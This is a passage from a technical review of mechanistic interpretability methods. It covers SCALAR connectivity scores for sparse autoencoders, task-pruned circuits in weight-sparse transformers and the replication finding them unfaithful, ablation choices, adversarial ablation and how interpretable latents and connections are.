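In GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, Staircase SAEs have a reported gain of 38.7% on the relative score. The Staircase pairs span feedforward blocks and have twice as many possible edges as the TopK pairs. Their absolute scores were worse at all three layers tested, by 6% at layer 1, 9% at layer 6 and 56% at layer 11. Fillingham and colleagues take the relative gain as preliminary evidence that their findings carry over to realistic models, but the gain comes mainly from dividing by the larger number of possible edges. Latents of the two kinds were about equally interpretable in a blinded comparison, but that comparison did not test how many connections they need.

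The test was also much smaller, because each TopK SAE has 24,576 latents and every edge count can require that many forward passes. It used three prompts and four edge counts: 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Because the points are joined by straight lines, nearly all of the area depends on the results at 10,000 and 1,000,000 edges.

A million edges is less than 0.2% of the roughly 604 million possible ones, or about 41 per downstream latent for a TopK pair. So this test, unlike the one on the toy model, concentrates on graphs that someone might read. The cut-down models did badly in this range, with an average KL divergence (the area divided by a million) of 6.1 to 8.3 nats for the TopK pairs and 6.5 to 10.3 for the Staircase pairs. Giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would result in at most 10.8. Cutting separately trained SAEs down to a few dozen connections per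 latent seems to destroy most of the model's ability to predict text, although a poor ranking of the edges may be partly responsible.

### Separating connections from reconstruction

A high score can mean that a pair needs many connections or that its SAEs reconstruct activations poorly. To separate these, Fillingham and colleagues also computed a variant that compares each cut-down model with the model that has both SAEs inserted and every connection intact. Both models include the SAEs' errors, so the difference between them is mostly the effect of cutting.

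The variant shows what the Jacobian penalty does at layer 2. Dividing the published areas by 262,144 gives these averages in nats:

| Penalty strength | KL from the original model | KL from the model with all edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 0.0033 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 0.0047 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.54 | 0.04 |

A moderate penalty improves both measures. As the penalty gets stronger, cutting edges has less and less effect, but the predictions end up much further from the original model's because the SAEs have become inaccurate. The ordinary SCALAR score doesn't show the gain in sparsity at high penalties. The isolated score does, but it leaves out the loss of accuracy, and even an SAE whose latents never fired would get a perfect score. It should therefore be reported with the KL divergence of the model with all edges intact.

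At layer 3, the isolated score was worse with every penalty than with none, so poor reconstruction does not fully explain the Jacobian SAEs' result there. At layer 0, the isolated score for the TopK pair was almost nine times the ordinary one, which suggests that the cut-down models were closer to the original than the model with all its edges was. This unexpected result is another reason not to put much weight on the sevenfold difference at that layer.

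The published isolated scores don't include Staircase SAEs. But Staircase SAEs increased the model's loss less than TopK SAEs with the same number of parameters did, so poor reconstruction probably doesn't explain their higher absolute scores in the later blocks.

### How much depends on the ranking

If the ranking puts an important edge near the bottom, the test cuts it early and the pair looks denser than it is. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the same warning about their 2024 version of the test. A SCALAR score is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many edges a pair needs, since a better ranking might preserve the predictions with fewer.

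Fillingham and colleagues report that rankings from two different random samples of data gave virtually identical scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the exact causal effects of edges between GPT-2 Small's components on one task, and found that an edge's effect often varied between inputs by about half of its average size. Gradient-based estimates added further noise. Both findings can hold, because averaging over 576 points would reduce variation of that size to about 2% of the mean. Rare latents are a bigger concern because they are active at so few of the points. If each point is one token and ten latents are active at a time, the average latent is active at about 11 of the points in a 512-latent SAE, but at only two in the widest Staircase SAE. The ranking is therefore probably less reliable for Staircase pairs, which could account for some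 of their higher absolute scores.

A common form of integrated gradients moves the model's input in even steps and weights each step equally, even though activations inside the model may change unevenly. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) prove in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the resulting scores can rank a less important edge above a more important one. SCALAR avoids this source of error because it moves the upstream latents themselves in even steps.

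A repeatable ranking can still favour one kind of unit over another. When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to find circuits for verb agreement, they needed somewhat more MLP neurons than SAE latents. The gap closed with RelP, an attribution method that treats the model's nonlinear parts as constants and needs only one backward pass. RelP improved the results a great deal for neurons, slightly for SAEs on MLP outputs, and not at all for SAEs on the residual stream. Differences of a few percent between SAE designs could also depend on the attribution method, so the SCALAR comparison would be worth repeating with a second method.

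KL divergence is not a perfect measure of the cut-down models' quality either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence had worse held-out performance. In these tests, activations from other inputs replaced the missing parts. When zeros replaced them instead, the share rose from 8.4% to 51.9% in one set of circuits. SCALAR also uses zeros, though zero is a more natural value for a latent, which is usually off, than for an attention head. The risk that KL divergence will mislead is greatest when few edges remain, because the decoded vector then contains only a few latents and may be very different from the activations that the next part of the model normally receives.

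## Pruning to one task and checking faithfulness

One way to find the circuit for a single task is to train a mask that selects which parts of a fixed model to keep, like the mask Drori trained between latents. SCALAR instead cuts connections in a fixed order. Gao and colleagues used such masks to compare weight-sparse transformers with dense ones, and found circuits small enough to trace by hand. But when Drori repeated the work in February 2026, he found that the procedure can produce a small, readable circuit that works differently from the model it came from.

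### The pruning algorithm

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the prompts come in pairs that differ only in the opening mark. In another, the right continuation depends on whether an earlier line defined a variable as a set or a string.

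The model's weights stay fixed during pruning. Each node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block takes input from a residual channel or writes to one) gets a parameter $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and the node is on when $\tau_i$ is positive:

$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \hat x_i = m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar x_i$ is its average over the pretraining text. A node that is off outputs $\bar x_i$ on every token of every prompt, which is called mean ablation. The mask is also the same for all prompts and tokens, so a circuit can't use different nodes for different examples.

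Training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k, \qquad k = \sum_i m_i$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the task and $k$ is the number of nodes kept. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, for example, a node ideally has to lower the task loss by more than 0.0001 nats to be worth keeping. As with Drori's mask over connections, the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid in place of the step function's gradient.

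The results depend heavily on settings such as $\lambda$ and the learning rate, so an automatic tuner does 256 pruning runs for each pair of model and task. The value of $k$ at the end of a run can be far from the best value for a given loss. Gao and colleagues therefore use bisection, repeatedly halving a range of candidate values, to find the $k$ at which the task loss is 0.15. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 86%.

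They also fit a scale and a shift to the pruned model's output scores, because its confidence is often poorly calibrated. They say it's unclear whether this is principled, and it gives the circuit some help that the original model didn't have.

### Pruning nodes but counting edges

The mask removes nodes, but Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size in edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. They prune nodes because it is computationally simpler, though they say pruning edges would be ideal. Their usual model has eight layers and a width of 2,048. If its MLPs have the standard shape, a node mask needs about 180,000 mask values. A dense model of that size has about 400 million weights.

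The number of edges is a better measure of how much there is to explain than the number of nodes, since circuits with the same number of nodes can have very different numbers of weights connecting them. But keeping two nodes also keeps any weight between them, even if the task doesn't use it, so the edge count is an upper limit on what the task requires. The pruning algorithm also keeps some nodes that hardly matter, and Gao and colleagues removed these by hand from the circuits they explained.

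For a fair comparison, the sparse and dense models had the same pretraining loss. The smallest circuit in each was found for a range of target losses, and the results were averaged over the tasks. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges than the dense model's.

Some of this difference comes from counting edges. In a dense model, twenty channels and the twenty neurons they feed have 400 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a few. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori's replication, counts nodes instead. On two of its three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the task and on whether one counts edges or nodes.

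Setting weights to zero doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make circuits smaller. When *Sparse but Not Simpler* removed 70% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, the circuits grew slightly, taking up 0.70 percentage points more of the model's nodes. This result probably differs from Gao and colleagues' because their networks could reorganise their computation during training to suit the few weights they had.

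### Evidence that the circuits are real

A circuit that performs a task by itself is sufficient for it. Gao and colleagues also tested whether their circuits are necessary, by ablating each circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task collapsed, even though the circuits contain a tiny fraction of the network's nodes.

The paper's best evidence is a prediction about how the full model fails. In one task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far with one attention head, and uses a second head to check whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If the full model also computes this average, a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list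 should lower the average enough that the model uses only one.

Both attacks worked, and the second also worked on dense models of similar ability, even though the circuit was not extracted from them. These results are much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a low task loss, because the pruning never used the attack prompts. However, Gao and colleagues had to edit the circuit by hand, removing a few redundant parts and rescaling two nodes to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

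Passing both the sufficiency and necessity tests is not conclusive, because the tests use different networks. The sufficiency test holds everything outside the circuit constant, while the necessity test leaves it working normally. A node could do different jobs in the two networks, and the circuit would still pass both tests.

### Causal scrubbing

A stricter test is Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method for checking an explanation of how a network performs a task. The explanation has to state what each important node represents and which nodes are irrelevant. Suppose it states that one neuron represents the kind of quotation mark that opened a string, and that a second neuron plays no part. Two kinds of replacement should then leave the model's performance unchanged:

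- replacing the first neuron's activation with its activation on any other prompt that has the same kind of quotation mark
- replacing the second neuron's activation with its activation on any prompt at all

The algorithm works backward from the output to the input, randomly choosing at each step among all the replacements that the explanation permits. If average performance falls, the explanation has left something out. Redwood Research acknowledges that some incorrect explanations can still pass the test.

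Even if a task doesn't need the information in a node, the rest of the model may still depend on the node's activation staying in its normal range. Replacing that activation with one from a random prompt keeps it in that range, and the new value has no connection to the correct answer. An average may be a value that the node never takes, and using one also removes variation that could have revealed a problem.

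An invented example shows how much mean ablation can miss. A circuit keeps one neuron, which raises the score of the double quotation mark relative to the single one by 1 when the double mark is correct and lowers it by 1 when the single mark is correct. A discarded neuron raises or lowers the score by 2 in the same cases. The two marks are equally common, so the discarded neuron's average is zero.

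| Discarded neuron | Score difference when "double" is correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 100% |
| Fixed at its average | 1 | 100% |
| Taken from a random prompt | 3 or −1 | 50% |

The discarded neuron supplies two thirds of the model's score margin for the correct answer, but under mean ablation the model still gets every prompt right without it. The task loss rises from 0.05 to 0.31, which would miss the target of 0.15. The fitted scale can multiply the output scores by 3, which would bring the loss back to 0.05. When the neuron's activations are instead replaced with activations from random prompts, accuracy falls to chance, which clearly shows that the neuron matters.

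Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. On some tasks, but far from all, they could interchange activations of a node that were supposed to have the same meaning. In early experiments, they also found it much harder to get good results when they replaced discarded nodes with activations from random text instead of averages.

They still think mean ablation is a reasonable compromise. It gives more complete circuits than swapping activations between the two prompts of a pair, which misses anything the prompts share. For example, if both prompts use the same variable name, the part of the circuit that copies the name appears to do nothing. They also argue that unusual activations should harm a circuit far more often than they help it, so mean ablation should rarely make a circuit look better than it is.

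That argument would be convincing for a circuit chosen in advance. But pruning searches an enormous number of possible circuits for one with a low loss, so it can find the rare ones in which unusual activations happen to lower the loss.

### Four failures in a replication

Drori had reason to suspect this because earlier work had found that similar masks can get good results on vision tasks from a network with random weights, which has no circuits to find. For his replication, he pruned his two-layer short-story models on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" in prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach, he"; choosing "him" or "her" in prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"; and deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark or a full stop. Many of the circuits looked interpretable, but he found four ways they could misrepresent the original model.

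Drori changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No sensible model of English would continue the sentences this way, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task.

The nonsense circuit is three times as large, which is somewhat reassuring. The task also isn't pure nonsense, since the model represents the gender of names and pruning only had to connect that representation to the wrong words. Still, 30 nodes is few enough that a small circuit with a low loss isn't evidence that the model performs the computation. A nonsense version of each task would be a useful control. If the real circuit isn't clearly smaller than the nonsense one, its size is little evidence that the model performs the task.

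In the original model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name, which is how one would expect the model to find the right pronoun. Pruning removed all the nodes that determine where this head attends, so in the pruned model it attends equally to every token. The pruned model still gets the right answer because the only value channels it kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the head doesn't need to locate the name.

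Some nodes played different roles in the pruned model than in the original. In a circuit for the "him" or "her" task, one node had a negative activation on female names, but in the original model its activation was positive on male names. In another circuit for the same task, a node detected the gender of the first name and used it to adjust the final prediction, but in the original its activation on the last token did not depend on the first name. A third node identified questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

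These results are perhaps the most worrying for anyone who labels nodes by looking at a circuit, because labels that are accurate for the pruned model may be wrong for the model they are meant to explain.

**Wrong generalisation.** In the "him" or "her" task, Drori pruned only on prompts with one male and one female name. Two simple rules fit all of these prompts. The model could output the pronoun that matches the first name, which is correct, or the one that doesn't match the second name, which works only when the genders differ. One of the original models was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, compared with 89% of the others. A model using the wrong rule would have been wrong on nearly all the same-gender prompts.

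Drori pruned this model 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 runs that got the loss below 0.15. Many of the circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun on same-gender prompts, so they had learned only the wrong rule. Other runs with the same settings generalised well. A researcher who did a single run would not know which kind of circuit they had.

Together, the four failures show that the pruning method is unreliable. As Drori points out, they do not show that weight-sparse training is a bad idea. They also do not directly refute the published Python circuits, because he used smaller models, natural-language tasks and a different kind of ablation. The bracket attacks are evidence that at least one of those circuits captures something true about the full model.

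### The layernorm loophole

Layer normalisation, which divides a token's vector by its overall size, may explain why some of the small circuits have low loss. Pruning removes most of what the network writes to the residual stream, so the vector before the last normalisation is smaller than usual. Dividing by this smaller size amplifies the few useful contributions that remain.

Suppose that 100 nodes in the original model each write 0.1 in the direction that favours the correct token, for a total of 10, and that the whole vector has size 20. Dividing by that size makes the useful part 0.5. A circuit that keeps five of these nodes writes only 0.5 in that direction, but if the vector's size has fallen to 1, the useful part after division is still 0.5. The circuit looks as confident as the original even though it has lost 95% of the evidence. Dividing by the original model's 20 would have made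 the useful part only 0.025.

Drori tested this by running the original model on each batch and using its normalisation scales in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so the loophole matters a lot. He thinks freezing the scales is right in principle.

But freezing the scales had a mixed effect on generalisation. Circuits found with frozen scales did better on same-gender prompts in the model with a width of 3,072 but, to his surprise, worse in the model with a width of 1,024. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and used them for all 100 runs, so luck in the choice of settings may explain part of the difference between the models. Either way, freezing the scales did not make the circuits reliably faithful.

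### Zero or mean ablation

Gao and colleagues fix discarded nodes at their average (mean ablation), while Drori sets them to zero (zero ablation). He switched from mean ablation early in the project because zero ablation gave much smaller circuits at the same loss in nearly every comparison. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation may have been more faithful, even though it gave circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. A reader with experience of similar experiments replied that mean ablation had generally given them the smaller circuits, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

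Zero ablation often gave smaller circuits than mean ablation in Drori's experiments, although one would expect it to give larger ones. If a node is always close to 5, fixing it at its average changes almost nothing. Setting it to zero removes a constant that the rest of the model may rely on, so the circuit has to keep the node or make up for it somehow. The smaller circuits suggest that the unusual activations were helping the circuits, though Drori did not test this directly.

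The average also depends on the text it is taken over. An average over the task's own prompts gives the circuit all the information the prompts share, such as the fact that they are all Python code. Gao and colleagues average over the pretraining text instead, so their circuits have to supply more of this information themselves.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a third choice, fixing each discarded component at the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. This is meant to measure only the harm from losing the component's information, without the added harm from an unsuitable constant. It gives smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods. But given Drori's results, that is not clearly an advantage, because the constants are extra values one can adjust to make a circuit perform well.

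*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments differ and finds, for three well-known circuits, that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such details. The choice of ablation method can also change a study's conclusion. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removing 90% of a vision transformer's weights enlarged its circuits by 1.46 percentage points under mean ablation. When the ablation instead used activations from images of another class, the increase was only 0.18 points and could easily have been zero. Removing 70% of the weights enlarged the circuits under both methods.

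Reporting results under more than one kind of ablation is therefore a sensible minimum. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* keeps the selected units in its GPT-2 circuits the same and changes the ablation value from the average to zero. Its circuits still needed fewer edges than those built from transcoders. The comparison holds under both ablation values, but this doesn't show that the circuits are faithful, because both tests remove all the discarded units at once.

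### Ablation with an adversary

Removing everything outside the circuit at once is a weak test because the effects of the removed parts may cancel. Suppose two neurons contribute +5 and −5 to the correct token's score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a pruning algorithm will discard them. Removing only one would change the score by 5, so neither is irrelevant. In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on decomposing model parameters suggested that pruning systematically exploits this, since in a very large graph one can choose what to remove so that the errors cancel in just the way needed to get the right answer.

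The suggested remedy is to remove only some of the discarded parts, and to let an adversary choose which ones. Bushnaq and colleagues do this in their parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent $c$ has an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, and its strength $m_c$ can take any value in the range

$$g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A fully important subcomponent has to stay on, while an unimportant one can be on, off or anywhere in between. The output should remain accurate for every allowed combination of strengths. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses some random ones and some that an adversary finds by adjusting the strengths to increase the loss.

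To test whether the adversary matters, they pruned their four-layer language model on the sentence "The princess lost her crown", keeping only the subcomponents needed to predict "her" after "lost". The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability for three treatments of the discarded subcomponents.

| Pruning method | Subcomponents kept | All removed | Random strengths | Adversarial strengths |
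|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| With random strengths and an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit looks excellent in the first two tests but fails completely in the third. Pruning with random ablation strengths but no adversary gave a 14-subcomponent circuit that failed just as badly, so random ablation isn't a sufficient safeguard in this example.

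The small circuit captures part of the model's real mechanism. One of its two routes carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other responds to the verb "lost" by raising the probability of a pronoun. Both match the strongest routes in the larger circuit almost exactly. The circuit's six subcomponents also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". They lack the parts that suppress other predictions, but don't need them as long as everything that could produce those predictions is switched off.

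The increase from six parts to 150 is 25-fold, larger than the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models. The two ratios are not directly comparable because the units and models are different, but they make it hard to be confident about the 16-fold result until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter test. Drori also recommends repeating it, once there is a good measure of faithfulness to prune for.

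Both circuits also give "her" a much higher probability than the original model does. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as a further sign that circuits found without an adversary are unfaithful, but the larger circuit has the same problem when everything outside it is off. The cause is probably the loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct word rather than agreement with the original model. Gao and colleagues and Drori use the same kind of loss. Training a circuit to match the original model's probabilities, including its mistakes, would remove this incentive.

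The strict test is also meant to let us combine explanations. Suppose a decomposition had a separate component for every training example, each of which just reproduced the right output for that example. This lookup table would pass a test that removes all the other components, but it would tell us nothing about how the model works. Its components would interfere with one another if several were on at once, so requiring the output to stay accurate whichever unimportant components are on rules out such a decomposition. With this requirement, we can also merge the circuits for two examples and expect the result to work on both.

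But a strong enough adversary can also break a good circuit, by combining many tiny effects that would never occur together in practice. On ordinary text, the KL divergence between the decomposed and original models was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like their decomposition to be more robust than this, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable and have no firm rule for how much is enough. They suggest asking whether the circuit withstands the ablations someone would realistically want to perform. One useful restriction, described in the reply to Drori, is to make the adversary choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts so that it can't tailor them to each one.

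These choices affect the size of the circuit, so 150 is not the true number either. The test in the table lowered the probability from 1.000 to 0.443 with only four steps of search. Announcing the work, Bushnaq and colleagues say the results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks because those methods do not use an adversary.

### Size and loss as a target

Drori concludes that researchers should not aim purely for smaller circuits at a given loss. For example, his own switch to zero ablation improved the trade-off between circuit size and loss but probably made the circuits less faithful. Rescaling by layer normalisation, replacing an attention pattern with a uniform one and cancelling errors against each other also improve this trade-off.

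A direct measure of faithfulness would help, but it is unclear what it should be. Drori ranked nodes by how much removing each one from the original model raised the task loss, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits he examined scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. He suspects that they only keep other activations in their normal range. A circuit without them might still be a good explanation.

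For now, tests on new prompts seem more informative, especially when two plausible circuits predict different answers, as with the same-gender prompts, or when a circuit predicts a surprising mistake, as with the long lists.

### Masks between latents

Some of these failures are much less likely with Drori's earlier mask over connections in Pythia-70m. The sparse model has to reproduce the original's attention and MLP outputs in all six layers on ordinary text, rather than one choice between two words on a narrow set of prompts. Far fewer rules could fit all these outputs by chance, and the task can't be nonsense because the targets come from the original model. The sparse model also uses the original's attention patterns and normalisation scales, so it can't replace an attention pattern with a uniform one or gain from a smaller residual stream. The faithfulness loss discourages latents from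 changing roles when connections are removed.

Task pruning leaves the model's weights unchanged and can only choose among existing nodes, while Drori trains the latents together with the mask between them, which gives the mask more freedom. Training can therefore create latents that suit a sparse graph but do not correspond to steps in the original computation. This can happen even when the latents reproduce each layer's outputs, as it does in cross-layer transcoders that skip intermediate steps.

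Cancelling errors are a risk in both, because Drori's training only measures the effect of removing the connections together. If two of them contribute +5 and −5 to a latent, removing both leaves the latent unchanged, and the graph will omit two strong influences that the original model may depend on separately in other contexts.

One could check for this by turning random or adversarial subsets of the removed connections back on. If the removed connections are mostly interference between latents that never fire together, the reconstruction should barely change. If it changes a lot, $C$ understates how many connections matter. The test requires no new training. The adversary would need the same kind of restriction as in parameter decomposition, because it could surely find some harmful combination among about a billion connections.

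Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than his pruned circuits because pruning them does not directly minimise the loss on the model's predictions. He had not tested this, and suggests looking for prompts where an attribution graph leads to a clearly wrong prediction about what the model will do.

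## Testing whether fewer connections are easier to understand

A sparse graph can be faithful to the original model and still be hard to read. Calling it interpretable can mean that its latents have clear meanings, that its connections make sense, or that a person can follow a whole circuit from input to output. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, someone could label every latent correctly and still not know why a latent for "university" feeds into one for football clubs.

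### Single latents

Limiting the connections does not seem to make latents harder to interpret. Farnik and colleagues tested Jacobian SAEs with "fuzzing", in which a language model has to recognise a latent's activations from a written explanation. Jacobian SAEs and ordinary SAEs had very similar scores in Pythia-70m and in the odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410m.

Fillingham and colleagues used human judges to evaluate their Staircase SAEs, which reuse latents across layers. The judges compared 1,000 Staircase latents with 1,000 TopK latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, without knowing which were which. They preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the Staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times. If the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 26 votes, so the six-vote gap is well within chance variation. But the test could have missed a real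 difference of five percentage points.

Neither result shows a loss or a gain in interpretability. There was little reason to expect a gain, because a person or model labeling a latent sees the text on which it fires, not its inputs. Two latents that fire on the same tokens get the same score even if one has ten upstream connections and the other has ten thousand.

In the run with $C$ of about 100, Drori examined the first three alive latents from each of four dictionaries in the third and fourth layers, which kept him from picking the most interpretable ones. He collected the text that activated each latent most strongly and found a pattern for eleven of the twelve, such as function definitions or line breaks inside parentheses in code, though he put a question mark after one label ("repetitions/lists of things?"). The strongest activations tend to make latents look easier to interpret than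 they are, since a latent may respond to something else when it activates weakly.

### Trained and random networks

A high automated interpretability score is not enough to show that a latent represents a concept the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had randomised in various ways. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained models, even though a random network has learned no concepts. This is probably because a random network's activations still depend on which token it received, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to explain.

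Farnik and colleagues applied the same control to connections. They trained ordinary and Jacobian SAEs on a trained network and on a copy with re-initialised weights. With both kinds of SAE, a smaller share of the derivatives exceeded the thresholds in the trained network than in the copy. The Jacobian penalty also made a larger relative difference in the trained network. If the penalty could impose sparse connections on any network, it should have worked about as well on random weights, so the sparsity seems to come partly from what the network learned.

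However, this comparison uses fixed thresholds, so a random network could look denser just because all its derivatives are larger. Comparing the $L_p$ norms of the two networks would help to rule this out. The control also doesn't measure readability, because a network could learn sparse connections that nobody understands.

Drori reports no random control for his learned mask. One could train dictionaries and a mask in the same way on a re-initialised Pythia-70m and compare its curve of excess FVU against $C$ with the original model's. If the curves were similar, a low $C$ would be weak evidence about what the original model had learned.

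### Single connections

Researchers usually judge a connection by labeling both latents and asking whether the upstream one plausibly helps detect what the downstream one responds to. Drori did this for some of the largest virtual weights into his twelve latents, with mixed results.

| Downstream latent | Latents upstream of it | Drori's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, especially education | Similar biographies, and further upstream "university" and "faculty" | Makes sense |
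| News about companies or countries | "Business" and "corporation", country names, news outlets | Makes sense |
| Two or three of an object ("three apples") | "Multi-", "double-", "twin-" | Related but distinct |
| Tokens after "y" | Tokens after "digital", "visual", "real" | Unrelated |
| Capitalised words after "of" | "Of the" | Does not fit |

These judgements depend on accurate labels. "Digital", "visual" and "real" all end in "al", so the downstream latent may respond to certain word endings, and "after y" may be too narrow a label. The opposite mistake, seeing a meaningful connection where there is none, is probably more common, because people can think of a reason to connect almost any two concepts. A fairer test would mix real connections with random pairs of latents and see whether judges could pick out the real ones.

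Farnik and colleagues found the pairs of latents with the largest average derivatives generally interpretable, but they call the problem of interpreting pairs properly "very subtle and complex". They had expected the derivative to be larger when the two latents were more active, but in a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70m, the correlations were mostly around 0.1. So the connection between two latents is not necessarily strong on text that strongly activates both.

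Some of the connections that are easiest to understand reveal little about computation. In the pair that responds to "didn" and "couldn", the input and output latents represent the same thing, so the connection mainly shows that the information passes through the MLP. Likewise, the strongest inputs to Drori's biography latent are similar biography latents.

A connection can also look important on its own but matter little once others are considered. In their one-layer model, Turner and colleagues studied a latent that fires on line breaks in repetitive blocks of code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, yet its total input from position is roughly constant, because position also reaches the latent through attention and the two contributions nearly cancel. The latent gets similar input from attention on line breaks and on other whitespace, but strong negative weights from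 the other whitespace tokens keep it from firing on them. Understanding why it fires on line breaks therefore requires looking at connections from tokens on which it does not fire.

### Feature splitting

Drori's latent for capitalised words after "of", which has 169 upstream connections, is an example of feature splitting. It probably only requires a signal that the previous word was "of", but the dictionary has no single latent that provides one. Most of the 169 connections make sense individually, but listing them is a poor way to express such a simple rule.

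The reconstruction loss favours narrow latents because only 16 latents per dictionary can be active on a token. One narrow latent can represent "of" together with its context, while separate latents for the word and the context would take up two of the 16 places. The mask penalty favours a broad latent, since a single connection to a general "of" latent would add 1/169 as much to the penalty as connections to the narrow ones. A low $C$ may thus require broader latents, but a stronger penalty doesn't guarantee them, because training could instead remove most of the "of" connections and make the downstream latent less accurate.

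Absorption adds to the problem by stopping a broad latent from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. In an example from *Feature Hedging* (2025), a latent for cities in the USA doesn't activate on "New York" or "Detroit", which have their own latents. A downstream latent that detects any American city would then need three connections. Someone who saw only the connection from the broad latent would wrongly conclude that the downstream latent doesn't respond to New York.

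There may be no correct number of latents for "of". Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some of these latents added information the smaller SAE had missed. They also found that single latents can be broken down further. If they are right, $C$ depends partly on how finely a dictionary of a given width divides concepts.

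Drori suggests two remedies. The first is to use Matryoshka SAEs, which favour broad concepts. The second is to keep the dictionary unchanged and group related latents into "supernodes" when drawing the graph, as Ameisen and colleagues do. He doesn't find grouping ideal but notes that it has worked well for them.

Grouping latents is legitimate when their virtual weights to the downstream latent are similar. If all the "of" latents have weights close to 2, one connection describes them well. If some have a weight of 3 and others −1, a single "of" node would hide the fact that some contexts excite the downstream latent and others inhibit it. The spread of weights within a group is easy to check, and anyone who groups latents should report it.

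Lucius Bushnaq, who also worked on the parameter decomposition with adversarial ablations, argues that the problem goes deeper. Different circuits may need both broad and specific concepts. In his example, a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose directions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal is a combination of the attributes. Suppose that one later circuit detects elephants and another measures furriness:

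| Dictionary | Connections to detect an elephant | Connections to measure furriness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animal latents | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 attribute latents | 50 | 1 |
| Both | 51 | 1,001 |

The third dictionary has the worst counts, even though it looks like the obvious solution. To avoid counting the elephant twice, the dictionary has to split its representation between the "elephant" latent and the attribute latents, for example with half from each set. The elephant circuit then gets only half its input from the "elephant" latent and needs the attribute latents for the rest, while the furriness circuit needs all the animal latents.

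If real models are like this, no mask over latents can give both circuits few connections without losing accuracy. Drori's "of" latent is consistent with the argument, but ordinary feature splitting would explain it just as well. He thinks his method could perhaps be adapted, or that one could accept the issue as annoying but not fatal.

The example also shows that a connection count can overstate how hard a circuit is to understand. All 1,000 weights into the furriness circuit follow from one direction in the space, so a person who knew that direction could describe the circuit in a sentence. Only a few animals are active on any given text, so a graph for a single prompt would also stay small.

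Drori's examples are not strong evidence for or against sparse connections being easier to understand. He expects obvious gains when latents have fewer than about 20 connections, but at $C = 100$, half of the alive latents have at least five times that many.

### Explaining single weights

In a weight-sparse transformer, a connection is a single nonzero weight, so one can remove it and see where the model's predictions change. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this for a large sample of MLP weights. For each weight, they gave a language model the places in the text that accounted for 90% of the change, with eight tokens of context on each side. The language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a candidate rule for where the weight should matter.

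To score a rule $f$, they switch the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}$$

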